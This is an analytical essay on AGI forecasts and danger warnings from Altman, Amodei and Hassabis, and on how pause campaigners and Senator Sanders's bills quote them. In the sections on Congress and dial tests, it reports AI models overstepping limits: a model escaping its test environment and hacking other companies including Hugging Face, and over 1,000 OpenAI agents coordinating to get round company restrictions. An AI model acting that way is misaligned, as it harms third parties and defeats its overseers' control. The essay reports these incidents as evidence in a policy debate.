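# AI executives' AGI predictions in the case for a pause: hype or recklessness?

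## The executives, their predictions and the campaign for a pause

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which are all trying to build AGI, have said publicly for years that it is coming, and by 2026 they were predicting it in a few years or less. They have also warned that it could end in catastrophe, possibly human extinction. Campaigners for a pause in AI development quote them on both points, and people disagree about how much executives' statements about technology their own companies are building should count as evidence.

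In this debate, a pause is a halt to the training of more capable AI systems, usually one that governments would impose. Pacing, the executives' own word in 2026, means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. Superintelligence, a step beyond AGI, is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Some campaign groups aim their demands at superintelligence.

Sam Altman runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Dario Amodei left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and is its chief executive. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on predicting protein structures. He stepped down as chief executive in August 2026 and became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet (Nolan, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*,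 2026). He said at the time that AGI was "close at hand" and that leaving daily operations would let him concentrate on its broader development (ANI, *Alphabet AI Shakeup*, 2026).

### What each of them means by AGI

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Franzen (2026) repeats this wording in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*.

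Hassabis instead wants a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he does not accept strong scores on narrow tests as a substitute, according to Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon'*. He proposes what he calls the Einstein Test, in which researchers train a system only on what people knew before one of Einstein's discoveries and then see whether it can make the discovery unaided. Kanchwala gives a cut-off of 1911, with general relativity (1915) as the target, while 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, gives a cut-off of 1901, with the papers of 1905 as the target. Either version requires original science that very few people with jobs could produce, so a system could pass OpenAI's test and fail this one.

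Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) repeats the definition from his earlier essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. By this definition, the system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It can use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can, and it can complete tasks of hours, days or weeks by itself. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The hardware that trained it can run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can work separately or together. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". One such genius might count as AGI on most definitions, but millions of them thinking that fast come closer to what other people call superintelligence.

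The dates given by the three therefore can't be compared directly. Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that AGI was once a term used in technical papers and that its meaning has since shifted.

### The timeline statements

A timeline statement is a public claim about when AGI, or something close to it, will arrive. All three executives made such claims in 2023. In May, Hassabis gave his estimate at a Wall Street Journal event, and Altman published a post on the governance of superintelligence with two OpenAI colleagues, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. In August, Amodei gave the earliest date of the three on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, but for a lesser achievement, a model that would pass for a well-educated person in a conversation of an hour or so. Altman wrote about superintelligence again in his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*.

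In a February 2025 blog post, Altman wrote that AGI was "coming into view". Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, quotes this beside Amodei's "could come as early as 2026" and presents both as claims about AGI, although Amodei had been writing about powerful AI. Amodei gave a range of 2026 to 2030 in a longer statement after the international AI summit in Paris that same month. That statement now appears without a date on ControlAI's campaign page *What is AI Extinction Risk?*.

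Altman was more direct on the podcast *Invest Like the Best* in 2026, where he said AGI was very close and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model was near the threshold, according to 龙's report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. The Shanghai news site 澎湃新闻 (The Paper) gives the fullest sequence of Hassabis's 2026 estimates in *从"三到五年"到"两到三年"，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026).

| Date | Speaker | Claim (quotation marks for exact words) | Term | Hedge | Source |
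|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Hassabis | A few years, perhaps within a decade | AGI | "could be" | Wall Street Journal event |
| May 2023 | Altman, with Brockman and Sutskever | AI beyond expert level in most domains "within the next ten years" | Superintelligence | "conceivable" | OpenAI post |
| August 2023 | Amodei | "two or three years" | A model like a well-educated human | "could happen" | Patel's podcast |
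| September 2024 | Altman | "a few thousand days" | Superintelligence | "it may take longer" | *The Intelligence Age* |
| October 2024 | Amodei | "could come as early as 2026" | Powerful AI | Could take much longer | Barfield |
| January 2025 | Amodei | "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" in two to three years | None | None reported | Kanchwala |
| February 2025 | Altman | "Systems that start to point to AGI are coming into view" | AGI | "start to point to" | Barfield |
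| February 2025 | Amodei | "by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)" | "country of geniuses in a datacenter" | "Possibly" | ControlAI |
| Until early 2026 | Hassabis | Five to ten years | AGI | At least | 程 |
| January 2026 | Amodei | "as little as 1–2 years away" | Powerful AI | "could also be considerably further out" | Amodei |
| April 2026 | Hassabis | Within five years | AGI | Very likely | 澎湃新闻 |
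| June 2026 | Hassabis | Three to five years | AGI | Give or take a year | 澎湃新闻 |
| 2026, before GPT-6 | Altman | Very close | AGI | None reported | 龙 |
| August 2026 | Hassabis | "close at hand" | AGI | None reported | ANI |
| October 2026 | Hassabis | Two to three years; "I'm updating nearer and nearer" | AGI | None reported | Kanchwala |

Much of this wording gives only the earliest date for a forecast. "Could come as early as 2026" is compatible with powerful AI arriving in 2026 or in 2050, so an uneventful 2026 would not refute it. Altman's "few thousand days" could mean about five and a half years (2,000 days) or about eleven (4,000 days). His sentence of February 2025 gives no date and describes systems that "start to point to" AGI, which fall short of AGI itself. The exception is Amodei's "almost certainly no later than 2030", which sets a latest date that readers can hold him to.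 He was less definite in January 2026, when he saw a strong chance that powerful AI would come very soon but allowed in the same essay that AI might not advance anywhere near as fast as he imagined.

The dates have also moved. Amodei's earliest date, counted from when he spoke, slipped from 2026 to the start of 2027, while Hassabis, long the most cautious of the three, moved his estimate earlier. His "at least five to ten years" in 2025 meant 2030 or later, whereas two to three years from October 2026 means late 2028 to late 2029. The gap between the two men shrank from three or four years to less than two. Exactly how Hassabis's estimate changed is somewhat uncertain, since other outlets, as Kanchwala notes, report longer windows from his appearances at Davos and at a summit in India in February 2026. Kanchwala also cautions that the executives define their terms differently and that agreement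 on a number does not make it right.

### September 2026: "the AGI era"

OpenAI's leaders then began to speak of AGI in the present tense. On 3 September 2026 the company released GPT-6 Astra, and Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". He told reporters he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). The company made no such claim officially (Horne, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*). Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also referred to AGI's arrival that week (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

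Brockman qualified the announcement. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, relays a report that Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft had contained terms that depended on AGI's arrival. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman said that this contractual trigger was gone and that AGI was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler interprets this as describing a marketing term. Altman apparently agreed. A few days before the launch, he told a podcast that AGI was "a very poorly defined term" and "like an irrelevant marketing term", according to Hermes (2026), in *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era*, a blog post and so a weaker source than the press reports.

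Seven weeks later Hassabis still placed AGI two to three years away, so by his definition Astra had not reached it. The disagreement is awkward for anyone who quotes these men as a group. In the autumn of 2026 a campaigner could cite OpenAI's president for the view that AGI had arrived and Google DeepMind's chair for the view that it would arrive around 2029. The person who had said AGI was "coming into view" had since dismissed the term "AGI".

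### Danger statements

A danger statement is a public claim that AGI could cause catastrophe or extinction. A person can consistently make a danger statement without making a timeline statement, or the reverse, but the case for a pause now relies on both. If AGI were dangerous but fifty years away, safety researchers would have decades to work before a pause was needed. If it were harmless, there would be no reason to pause even if it were only two years away.

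Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed the best-known statement on AI's dangers, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023. In a single sentence, the signatories hold that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent scientists in the field, also signed. The statement includes no date, probability or remedy, which helps explain why people who disagree about all three could sign it.

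Hassabis has since said that he signed the statement because he thought credible people should oppose the idea that there was no risk at all, though he would have liked a further sentence about the benefits of AI. He also said that nobody knew how large the risk was or when it might occur.

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei writes that powerful AI may be very near and that the world is "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". He does not conclude that development should stop, and he criticises people who called for extreme measures in 2023 and 2024 without the evidence to justify them. He favours limited rules for now, but thinks there is a decent chance that much more significant action will become necessary once there is stronger evidence of imminent and concrete danger.

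### The 2023 letter and the campaign groups

In March 2023, two months before the extinction statement, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories, including Bengio and Elon Musk, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories did not quickly agree, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

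None of the three executives signed. Hassabis objected fiercely. He argued that only the people who signed would stop, whereas a useful pause would have to cover the whole world, including China, and he could not see who would monitor it. He also thought that a pause could make matters worse. Chips and data centres would keep improving during a ten-year pause, so by the end a talented programmer at home might have the computing power of a present-day data centre. Anyone could then join a race previously limited to a few leading laboratories whose heads all know each other.

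The objection about enforcement is strong against the voluntary six-month pause the letter called for, but weaker against a treaty with inspectors, which is roughly what campaigners later demanded. The argument about chips holds only if a pause restricts training but not hardware, and governments could in principle restrict both.

Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, that has worked on the dangers of superintelligence since the early 2000s. He wanted governments to shut down frontier AI development outright, and to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike if a country refused to join the ban. MIRI now calls for an international agreement to halt progress towards superintelligence.

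Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded the protest movement PauseAI in 2023. Its members want an international treaty that stops the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers can build them safely and under democratic control. The Future of Life Institute, which had earlier called for a six-month pause, began collecting signatures in October 2025 for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until there is broad scientific consensus that the work can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies politicians, calls for a prohibition on superintelligent AI "as a first step", along with restrictions on the key capabilities that would make it possible.

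PauseAI wants to halt training now, while the other three groups aim to prevent superintelligence. Most of the executives' timelines are for AGI or powerful AI. Campaigners argue that these would lead to superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. ControlAI quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, whose scenario *AI 2027* has companies building AI at the level of human experts early in 2027, handing AI research over to it, and reaching superintelligence by the end of that year. If the interval is that short, a date for AGI is nearly a date for superintelligence, but if it is long, the executives' timelines support an immediate ban much less.

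Campaigners cite these statements as evidence that a pause is urgent, but the evidence is weak if the executives' predictions are sales talk. If the predictions are sincere, the executives appear to be knowingly putting everyone else's lives at grave risk.

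## How pause campaigners quote the executives, and with what effect

Campaigners use the executives' words to support three claims. They may present an executive as an expert whose forecast deserves weight, or cite a company's plans as proof that it is trying to build superintelligence. They may also treat a warning as an admission, on the grounds that people who sell AI have a financial reason to call it safe. The suspicion of hype most weakens the expert forecasts, because a forecast from someone selling the product is poor evidence. A company's declared goal is still evidence of what it is spending its money on, even if its dates turn out to be wrong.

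### Experts, declared goals and admissions

On its campaign page about extinction, ControlAI prints Amodei's "2026 or 2027" statement under the heading "Quotes from experts", near Kokotajlo's scenario. Further up the page, it names all three executives among the "top AI experts" who signed the 2023 extinction statement. The label "expert" suits Hassabis and Amodei, who have both led AI research, better than Altman, who is an entrepreneur and investor. But skill at building AI systems does not guarantee skill at predicting when they will reach a given level, and the two researchers' forecasts have moved in opposite directions.

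ControlAI also writes that top scientists, Nobel laureates and "even the CEOs of the largest AI companies" share the fear of extinction. The word "even" implies that the executives are credible because they are speaking against their own interests, as well as because of their knowledge.

An early PauseAI flyer cites warnings from Hinton, Bengio, the standard AI textbook's authors and "the CEOs of every major AI company", and argues that ignoring the experts would be "stunningly reckless". The flyer concedes that there is no complete consensus and that Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, disagrees. But it is wrong to include every major company's CEO. The Future of Life Institute, another campaign group, catalogued company leaders' public remarks about extreme risk in *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025) and found that Meta's leaders rarely address the subject.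 The catalogue identifies LeCun and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as the strongest opponents of extinction fears at any major AI company.

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* relied on AI companies' declared goals instead. According to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, the signatories object that leading AI companies are racing to build systems that could outthink people at nearly every cognitive task within "the coming decade". The signatories include Hinton, Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, former US national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. The institute now counts more than 134,000 signatures.

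People can accept this argument without trusting the companies' dates, but they need some reason to think the companies can build AGI. LeCun denies that they can. The Decoder reports that he thinks today's large language models are heading for a technological dead end, and that he called Amodei "intellectually dishonest" for warning about AGI while building it. The signatories also disagree about how much they are asking for. The text calls for a "prohibition", but Stuart Russell, a signatory who co-wrote the textbook, described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures and said it was not a ban "in the usual sense".

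The best example of campaigners using an admission came in June 2026, after Anthropic warned about AI systems that build their own successors. PauseAI's *Anthropic calls for an AI pause over safety concerns* quotes the group's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, who called the warning "a cry for help". He asked whether people should think AI was safe when the laboratory with the most powerful model was worried about losing control. The Future of Life Institute's *Anthropic warns of AI self-improvement risks, considers a pause* (2026) presents the warning as an echo of the institute's 2023 letter, which the companies had ignored. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's head, said the companies' growing recognition of the problem "should give everyone hope", and offered to work with anyone who agreed.

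PauseAI used the text to shame governments into acting, while the institute, using the same text, was also inviting a company to become an ally. Either way, an admission is persuasive only if the speaker had something to lose by making it. If talk of danger also makes a product sound powerful, the speaker may have had very little to lose.

### Joining a date to a danger

To argue for an urgent pause, campaigners have to show that AI is dangerous and that the danger is close, and they often support the two claims with statements made on different occasions. ControlAI's page is typical. It begins with the extinction statement of May 2023 and explains why nobody can reliably control AI. Under the question "How much time do we have?", it says that many experts expect superintelligence within a few years unless people act soon. It then calls for a prohibition. Near the bottom is Amodei's forecast,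 which he made in February 2025, 21 months after the extinction statement.

Combining two statements by one person is reasonable if the person still believes both and means the same technology each time. The second condition is harder to meet here, because the extinction statement refers only to "AI", while Amodei's forecast is about a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The part of the forecast that ControlAI quotes mentions profound economic, societal and security implications but not extinction. To connect the two statements, a reader has to assume that the geniuses are the AI that might cause extinction, or that they would soon build it. Amodei takes that possibility seriously, so combining the statements is fair to his general view. He hasn't called for a prohibition, though, so that conclusion is ControlAI's alone.

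ControlAI keeps both of his hedges, "possibly" and "almost certainly no later than 2030", which many newspaper accounts do not. But it doesn't say when he made the forecast. Someone who reads the page in late 2026 could easily take "2026 or 2027" for a new forecast by a man with recent inside knowledge, even though he had allowed in January 2026 that powerful AI might be considerably further away.

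PauseAI describes Anthropic's position more loosely. According to its headline, Anthropic "calls for" a pause, and the line below describes "a public plea". In the sentence PauseAI quotes, Anthropic says only that the world would benefit from having "the option" of a slowdown or a temporary stop, which is different from wanting a pause now. Anthropic also attached conditions. Several well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped.

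To its credit, PauseAI prints those conditions further down, so anyone who finishes the article can correct the headline. But Fournes repeats the stronger version in his own comments. He also says, "Anthropic have said it themselves: we don't have a lot of time", and adds that superintelligence "could be just around the corner". In the passage PauseAI quotes, Anthropic was discussing how long verification takes to set up. It said that earlier regimes for other technologies had needed decades to build the infrastructure and trust, and added, "We don't have that long." That is compatible with superintelligence arriving in 2027 or in 2040. Fournes comes close to presenting a remark about slow diplomacy as a prediction of when superintelligence will arrive.

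The Future of Life Institute's headline, in which Anthropic "considers a pause", is more accurate. Aguirre then went further, claiming that AI companies were recognising, "publicly and privately", that a pause or slowdown on certain paths was "crucial". He may know what executives say in private, but outsiders cannot check it.

These groups all quoted the executives accurately, but in each case the framing distorted the quotation, and it tended to imply more agreement with the campaign than the speaker had expressed.

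### From campaign pages to Congress

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, has used the executives' words more than any other American politician. In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a halt to building and upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed laws on safety, jobs and the environment. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026) opens with findings about nine business leaders and one scientist.

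Six of those ten entries are about jobs, and so are nearly all the predictions with dates. Amodei predicts that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, gives 12 to 18 months for the automation of most white-collar work, while Bill Gates and Jim Farley, the head of Ford, speak of the next decade. Hassabis compares AI to an industrial revolution ten times bigger and ten times faster. None of the entries gives a date for AGI. The only one that mentions extinction quotes Hinton, who doesn't run an AI company and who puts the chance that AI will "wipe us out" at 10 to 20 percent. The executives' forecasts that reached the bill were thus mostly about unemployment, which voters can picture more easily than AGI.

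A further set of findings lists industry leaders who have "called for regulation and reasonable pauses". For two of the three executives, it includes the conditions they set. Hassabis would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too, and Amodei was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, keeps the same conditions and dates the remarks to January and February 2026. The bill would not have met those conditions, because it would have stopped data center construction in the United States first and banned exports of AI hardware to any country without comparable laws, to press others to follow.

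Altman's entry is less well supported. It quotes 2023 calls for "some degree of coordination" among leading developers and for a global regulatory framework. These support the word "regulation" but not "reasonable pauses". In his May 2023 post on superintelligence, Altman argued that trying to stop its creation would be risky and difficult.

#### Promises in place of predictions

By August, Sanders was quoting the companies' promises about when they would stop or delay development. Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026) was first to report his letter to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg, in which he told them to "stand by your words". Sanders (2026) quotes three commitments. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause scaling, or delay new models, whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to follow its safety procedures. Meta said in 2025 that it would stop development if it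 judged that a model had reached a critical risk threshold and it could not mitigate the risk. OpenAI said the same year that it would "halt further development" of a model with "critical" capabilities until strong safeguards were in place.

It is easier for campaigners to hold a company to a promise than to a prediction. A company can disown a bad forecast by saying that the future is uncertain, but it is awkward to say that a safety commitment was only marketing. However, all three commitments were conditional, and the companies decide when the conditions hold. Sanders asserts that they do: "AI capabilities HAVE reached a critical threshold." He supports this with real and alarming events. A month earlier an OpenAI model had hacked into another company's computers, and Anthropic and Meta then found similar escapes in reviews of their own models. He also cites the first use of AI to create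 new viruses, and a remark by the head of the CIA that AI models are "akin to digital nuclear weapons". Those events make it reasonable to ask whether the companies' safeguards are adequate, but they do not show that any of the three had judged one of its own models critical. Still, a commitment that only the company can trigger is weak protection for everybody else, which is a good reason to want a law.

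#### The September bill

Sanders announced that law on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. He and Representative Greg Casar of Texas unveiled the bill on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department wrote safety rules. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

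Supporters of this bill cite executives' words mainly as admissions. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by his office, Sen. Bernie Sanders says company leaders "publicly acknowledge" that they don't fully understand the technology and that "it is escaping their control". The announcement supports the second point with the summer's incidents, including one in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet on their own and coordinated to get round the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The companies had acknowledged particular escapes, which is a narrower admission than a general loss of control. The announcement also repeats the safety commitments from August and says the bill "holds these frontier labs to their words". Common Dreams, a progressive news site, paired the announcement with an interview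 in which Altman said that week that "we have needed more time to catch up with safety, alignment, and security."

Neither the announcement nor the sponsors' summary cites an executive's date for AGI, but those dates matter a great deal to what the bill would do. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains. Most people in the field would call that AGI, so Hassabis's forecast of two to three years is also a forecast of when his company will be able to build something the bill would ban. Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" on the day of the announcement. If the bill had already been law, he would have come close to admitting a violation.

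The Associated Press report *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), published in Fortune, says that the bill has little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress and that President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight. Several current employees of AI companies nevertheless endorsed the bill by name. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, objected to "playing such games" with superintelligence. Existential catastrophe is the "most likely outcome" of the current path, according to Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind and was speaking for himself. These employees have less to gain from hype than a chief executive raising money, and they went much further than their employers by supporting a prohibition.

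### Does quoting them work?

Nobody appears to have isolated the effect of quoting a chief executive. Existing studies mostly vary the harm described rather than the source of the warning. Researchers could easily test the effect by showing people the same warning, attributed at random to Amodei, to an independent scientist or to nobody, and comparing how worried the groups became and what they were willing to do about it.

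Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) comes closest to testing how audiences respond when a message cites the executives. In a dial test, members of a focus group turn a dial up or down as they listen to a message, giving researchers a running record of what they like. Engagious ran two rounds, in late July and mid-August 2026, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In the first round, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

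Before the second round, news emerged of how far an OpenAI model had gone when it escaped its test environment and hacked targets including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Engagious replaced the three executives in the script with this story. Most participants had not heard it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says catastrophic risks no longer seemed like implausible fearmongering.

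A concrete incident probably persuades sceptical conservatives better than a billionaire's word, but this was not a controlled comparison. The writers also changed other parts of the script between rounds. They acknowledged that the risks sounded like Hollywood, and they replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising. Engagious reports neither the number of participants nor their dial scores, and the script presented the three names together, so a dislike of Musk could have affected the response to Amodei. Participants in the first round also supported all six of the policies on offer whether or not they feared catastrophe, so the executives' warnings may not have been necessary to win support for those policies.

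#### Extinction as a message

Better evidence exists about the subject of the executives' gravest warnings. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a pre-registered randomised trial with 3,467 British adults and published it in March 2026. Participants read about a particular harm from AI, and the researchers then measured their willingness to act. In its funding proposal on Manifund, a site where donors finance such projects, the organisation had planned to test eight conditions, covering harms such as job losses, warfare, surveillance and existential risk, and to measure real actions, such as signing a petition, as well as intentions.

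Human extinction was the least mobilising subject, scoring 14 on an index where environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58 and damage to relationships 38. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the scale is relative, so the 14 probably doesn't mean that 14% of people were willing to act. By the end, more than a quarter of all participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation, so the study measured more than stated agreement.

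Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat, and The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) likewise reports that AI-enabled warfare caused the most concern. Yet in this research, environmental harm was the issue most likely to move people to act. One likely reason is that people can do something about a proposed local data centre by going to a council meeting, whereas it is hard to know what to do about superintelligence.

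This is discouraging for campaigners who quote the 2023 extinction statement to the public, because they are leading with the subject that moved people least. The trial does not show whether a famous signatory would have improved the result, and it measured ordinary adults, who are not the only audience. ControlAI concentrates on politicians, and it has persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly while talking about extinction.

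Longer exposure may also work better than a short text. A talk and discussion at Harvard in March 2026 covered *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the answers of 89 people before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20% of the self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. There was no control group, and people who choose to attend such an event are unusual. Before it began, 93% of them agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority.

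In experiments by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, with about 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi found no sign that talk of extinction distracts the public from harms that AI is already causing, as some people worry it does.

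#### What the polls can and cannot show

Polls find plenty of support for slowing down. In a Gallup poll reported in October 2025, 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant AI capabilities developed more slowly. *UK Compass*, a report based on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 British adults, found overwhelming support for more active regulation. It tested reactions to five policy messages in real time, but not whether those reactions depended on who delivered the message.

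In a British survey reported in ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*, nearly six in ten people agreed with Amodei's 2025 claim that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. In the same survey, 57% thought that AI would lead to widespread unemployment. The similar figures suggest that people agreed with the prediction because they already feared for jobs, though the questions differ too much to be sure.

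Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause*, an opinion piece, blames the executives for the public mood. It says they told people for years that AI might replace them or worse, and now "seem baffled when people take them at their word". That is plausible, and it would mean that the executives' warnings had influenced public opinion more than any campaign. But the public has also seen layoffs, data centres and models that hack into other companies, and no poll separates the effect of the warnings from that of these developments.

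Protesters care about a wide range of things. About 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind in February 2026, in what Transformer calls Britain's biggest AI protest so far. PauseAI's leaders spoke about existential risk, while many of the marchers talked about water use, jobs or the theft of artists' work. Outside Meta's office the crowd shouted "no" when the announcer asked whether they trusted the technology giants with their jobs, their data and their children, so they would be hard to persuade by quoting a chief executive.

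### Andrew Ng's objection to testing messages

In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, says organisations do harm when they survey the public to find "whatever messages will turn people against AI". His example is a large British study, apparently Social Change Lab's, in which the extinction message failed and messages about warfare and the environment did better. He therefore expects a flood of messages on those themes. He says he respects the intellectual honesty of people who sincerely fear extinction, although he deeply disagrees with them.

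Ng compares this with nuclear power. He writes that oil companies spent years stoking fears about reactors, that those fears held the industry back, and that millions of people died early from air pollution from the fuels burned instead. He also blames AI companies that exaggerate the dangers to block free open-source competitors or to advertise how powerful their technology is. When someone argues against AI, Ng asks whether their position is consistent or whether they are promoting whatever seems likely to sway the public at the time.

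Campaigners do choose messages in the way he describes. Social Change Lab told prospective donors that it would supply "strategic intelligence for AI safety campaigns" and identify framings that increased people's intention to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) recommends reframing AI risk to emphasise harms closer to home, in order to mobilise the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes an event in Berkeley where people who normally make videos about romance novels or tech tips learned to warn their followers that rogue AI could wipe out humankind.

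Still, a well-tested message can be true, and Ng himself says that autonomous weapons, job losses and harm to children deserve serious attention. His complaint is stronger against a campaigner who fears extinction but talks only about water use. That campaigner misleads supporters about the reason for the campaign, and may also win a law that does nothing to prevent extinction, since a data centre that recycles its water can still train a superintelligence.

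Engagious's approach is in between. It planned to begin with worries people already had, such as jobs and children, and then "harness that credibility" to introduce catastrophic risks. Ng would presumably dislike the plan, but listeners hear about the catastrophic risks before anyone asks for their support. Engagious later replaced the executives with the Hugging Face incident because the executives had failed to convince conservatives. This also improved the argument, since a model that broke out and attacked other organisations is better evidence of danger than a chief executive's opinion that one might.

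## The dilemma, premise by premise

Written out, the dilemma has three premises:

1. The executives' predictions are either hype or sincere.
2. If they are hype, they are poor evidence that AGI is near, and the case for an urgent pause weakens.
3. If they are sincere, the executives are reckless, because they are building something that they believe could kill everyone.

Sceptics use the second premise against campaigners. According to Capacity's *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’* (2026), LeCun advised people to ignore chief executives because they have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell". He was responding to Amodei's forecasts of job losses, but his reasoning applies equally well to predictions of when AGI will arrive.

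Critics of the industry use the third premise against the executives. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) describes a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge to save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. No sane passenger would agree. A similar argument reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) offers the analogy of Boeing's head of safety announcing, just before takeoff, a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe.

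The executives are at fault in both cases, because they have either misled the public or endangered it. Campaigners have a problem only if the predictions are hype. They can accept the third premise and keep quoting the executives, because executives who act recklessly may still know how fast AI is advancing.

In *The Big Whine*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) reverses the third premise. He argues that executives who really feared a catastrophe would shut their companies down, and because they haven't, he doubts that they mean it. He compares them to a fertiliser company that announces that its product is a horrible carcinogen and keeps producing it by the truckload. But this argument assumes that anyone who sincerely fears a product will stop making it, and people often carry on with things that frighten them. The AI researcher David Krueger gave a Canadian parliamentary committee two reasons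 why AI executives might (transcript on openparliament.ca). They want to make a great deal of money, and they think somebody else will build AGI if they don't. Either reason would explain how a sincere person could keep going, though whether the second excuses them is a separate question.

### Hype and belief together

The first premise is the weakest. Hype is a claim made for its effect on investors, customers or lawmakers, whether or not the speaker believes it. An executive who expects AGI in 2028 and says so the week before a share sale to raise the price is both hyping and sincere.

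Several people on different sides of the debate think this is happening. Coxon insists that the warnings are "not a marketing stunt". Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, replies in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that the risks can be real and the warnings still be advertising. Serazio thinks the warnings help to sell AI "intentional or not". Krueger, who wants governments to stop the race, told the committee that executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products. He also thinks they are desperate, because they see themselves getting within a few years of building something that scares them.

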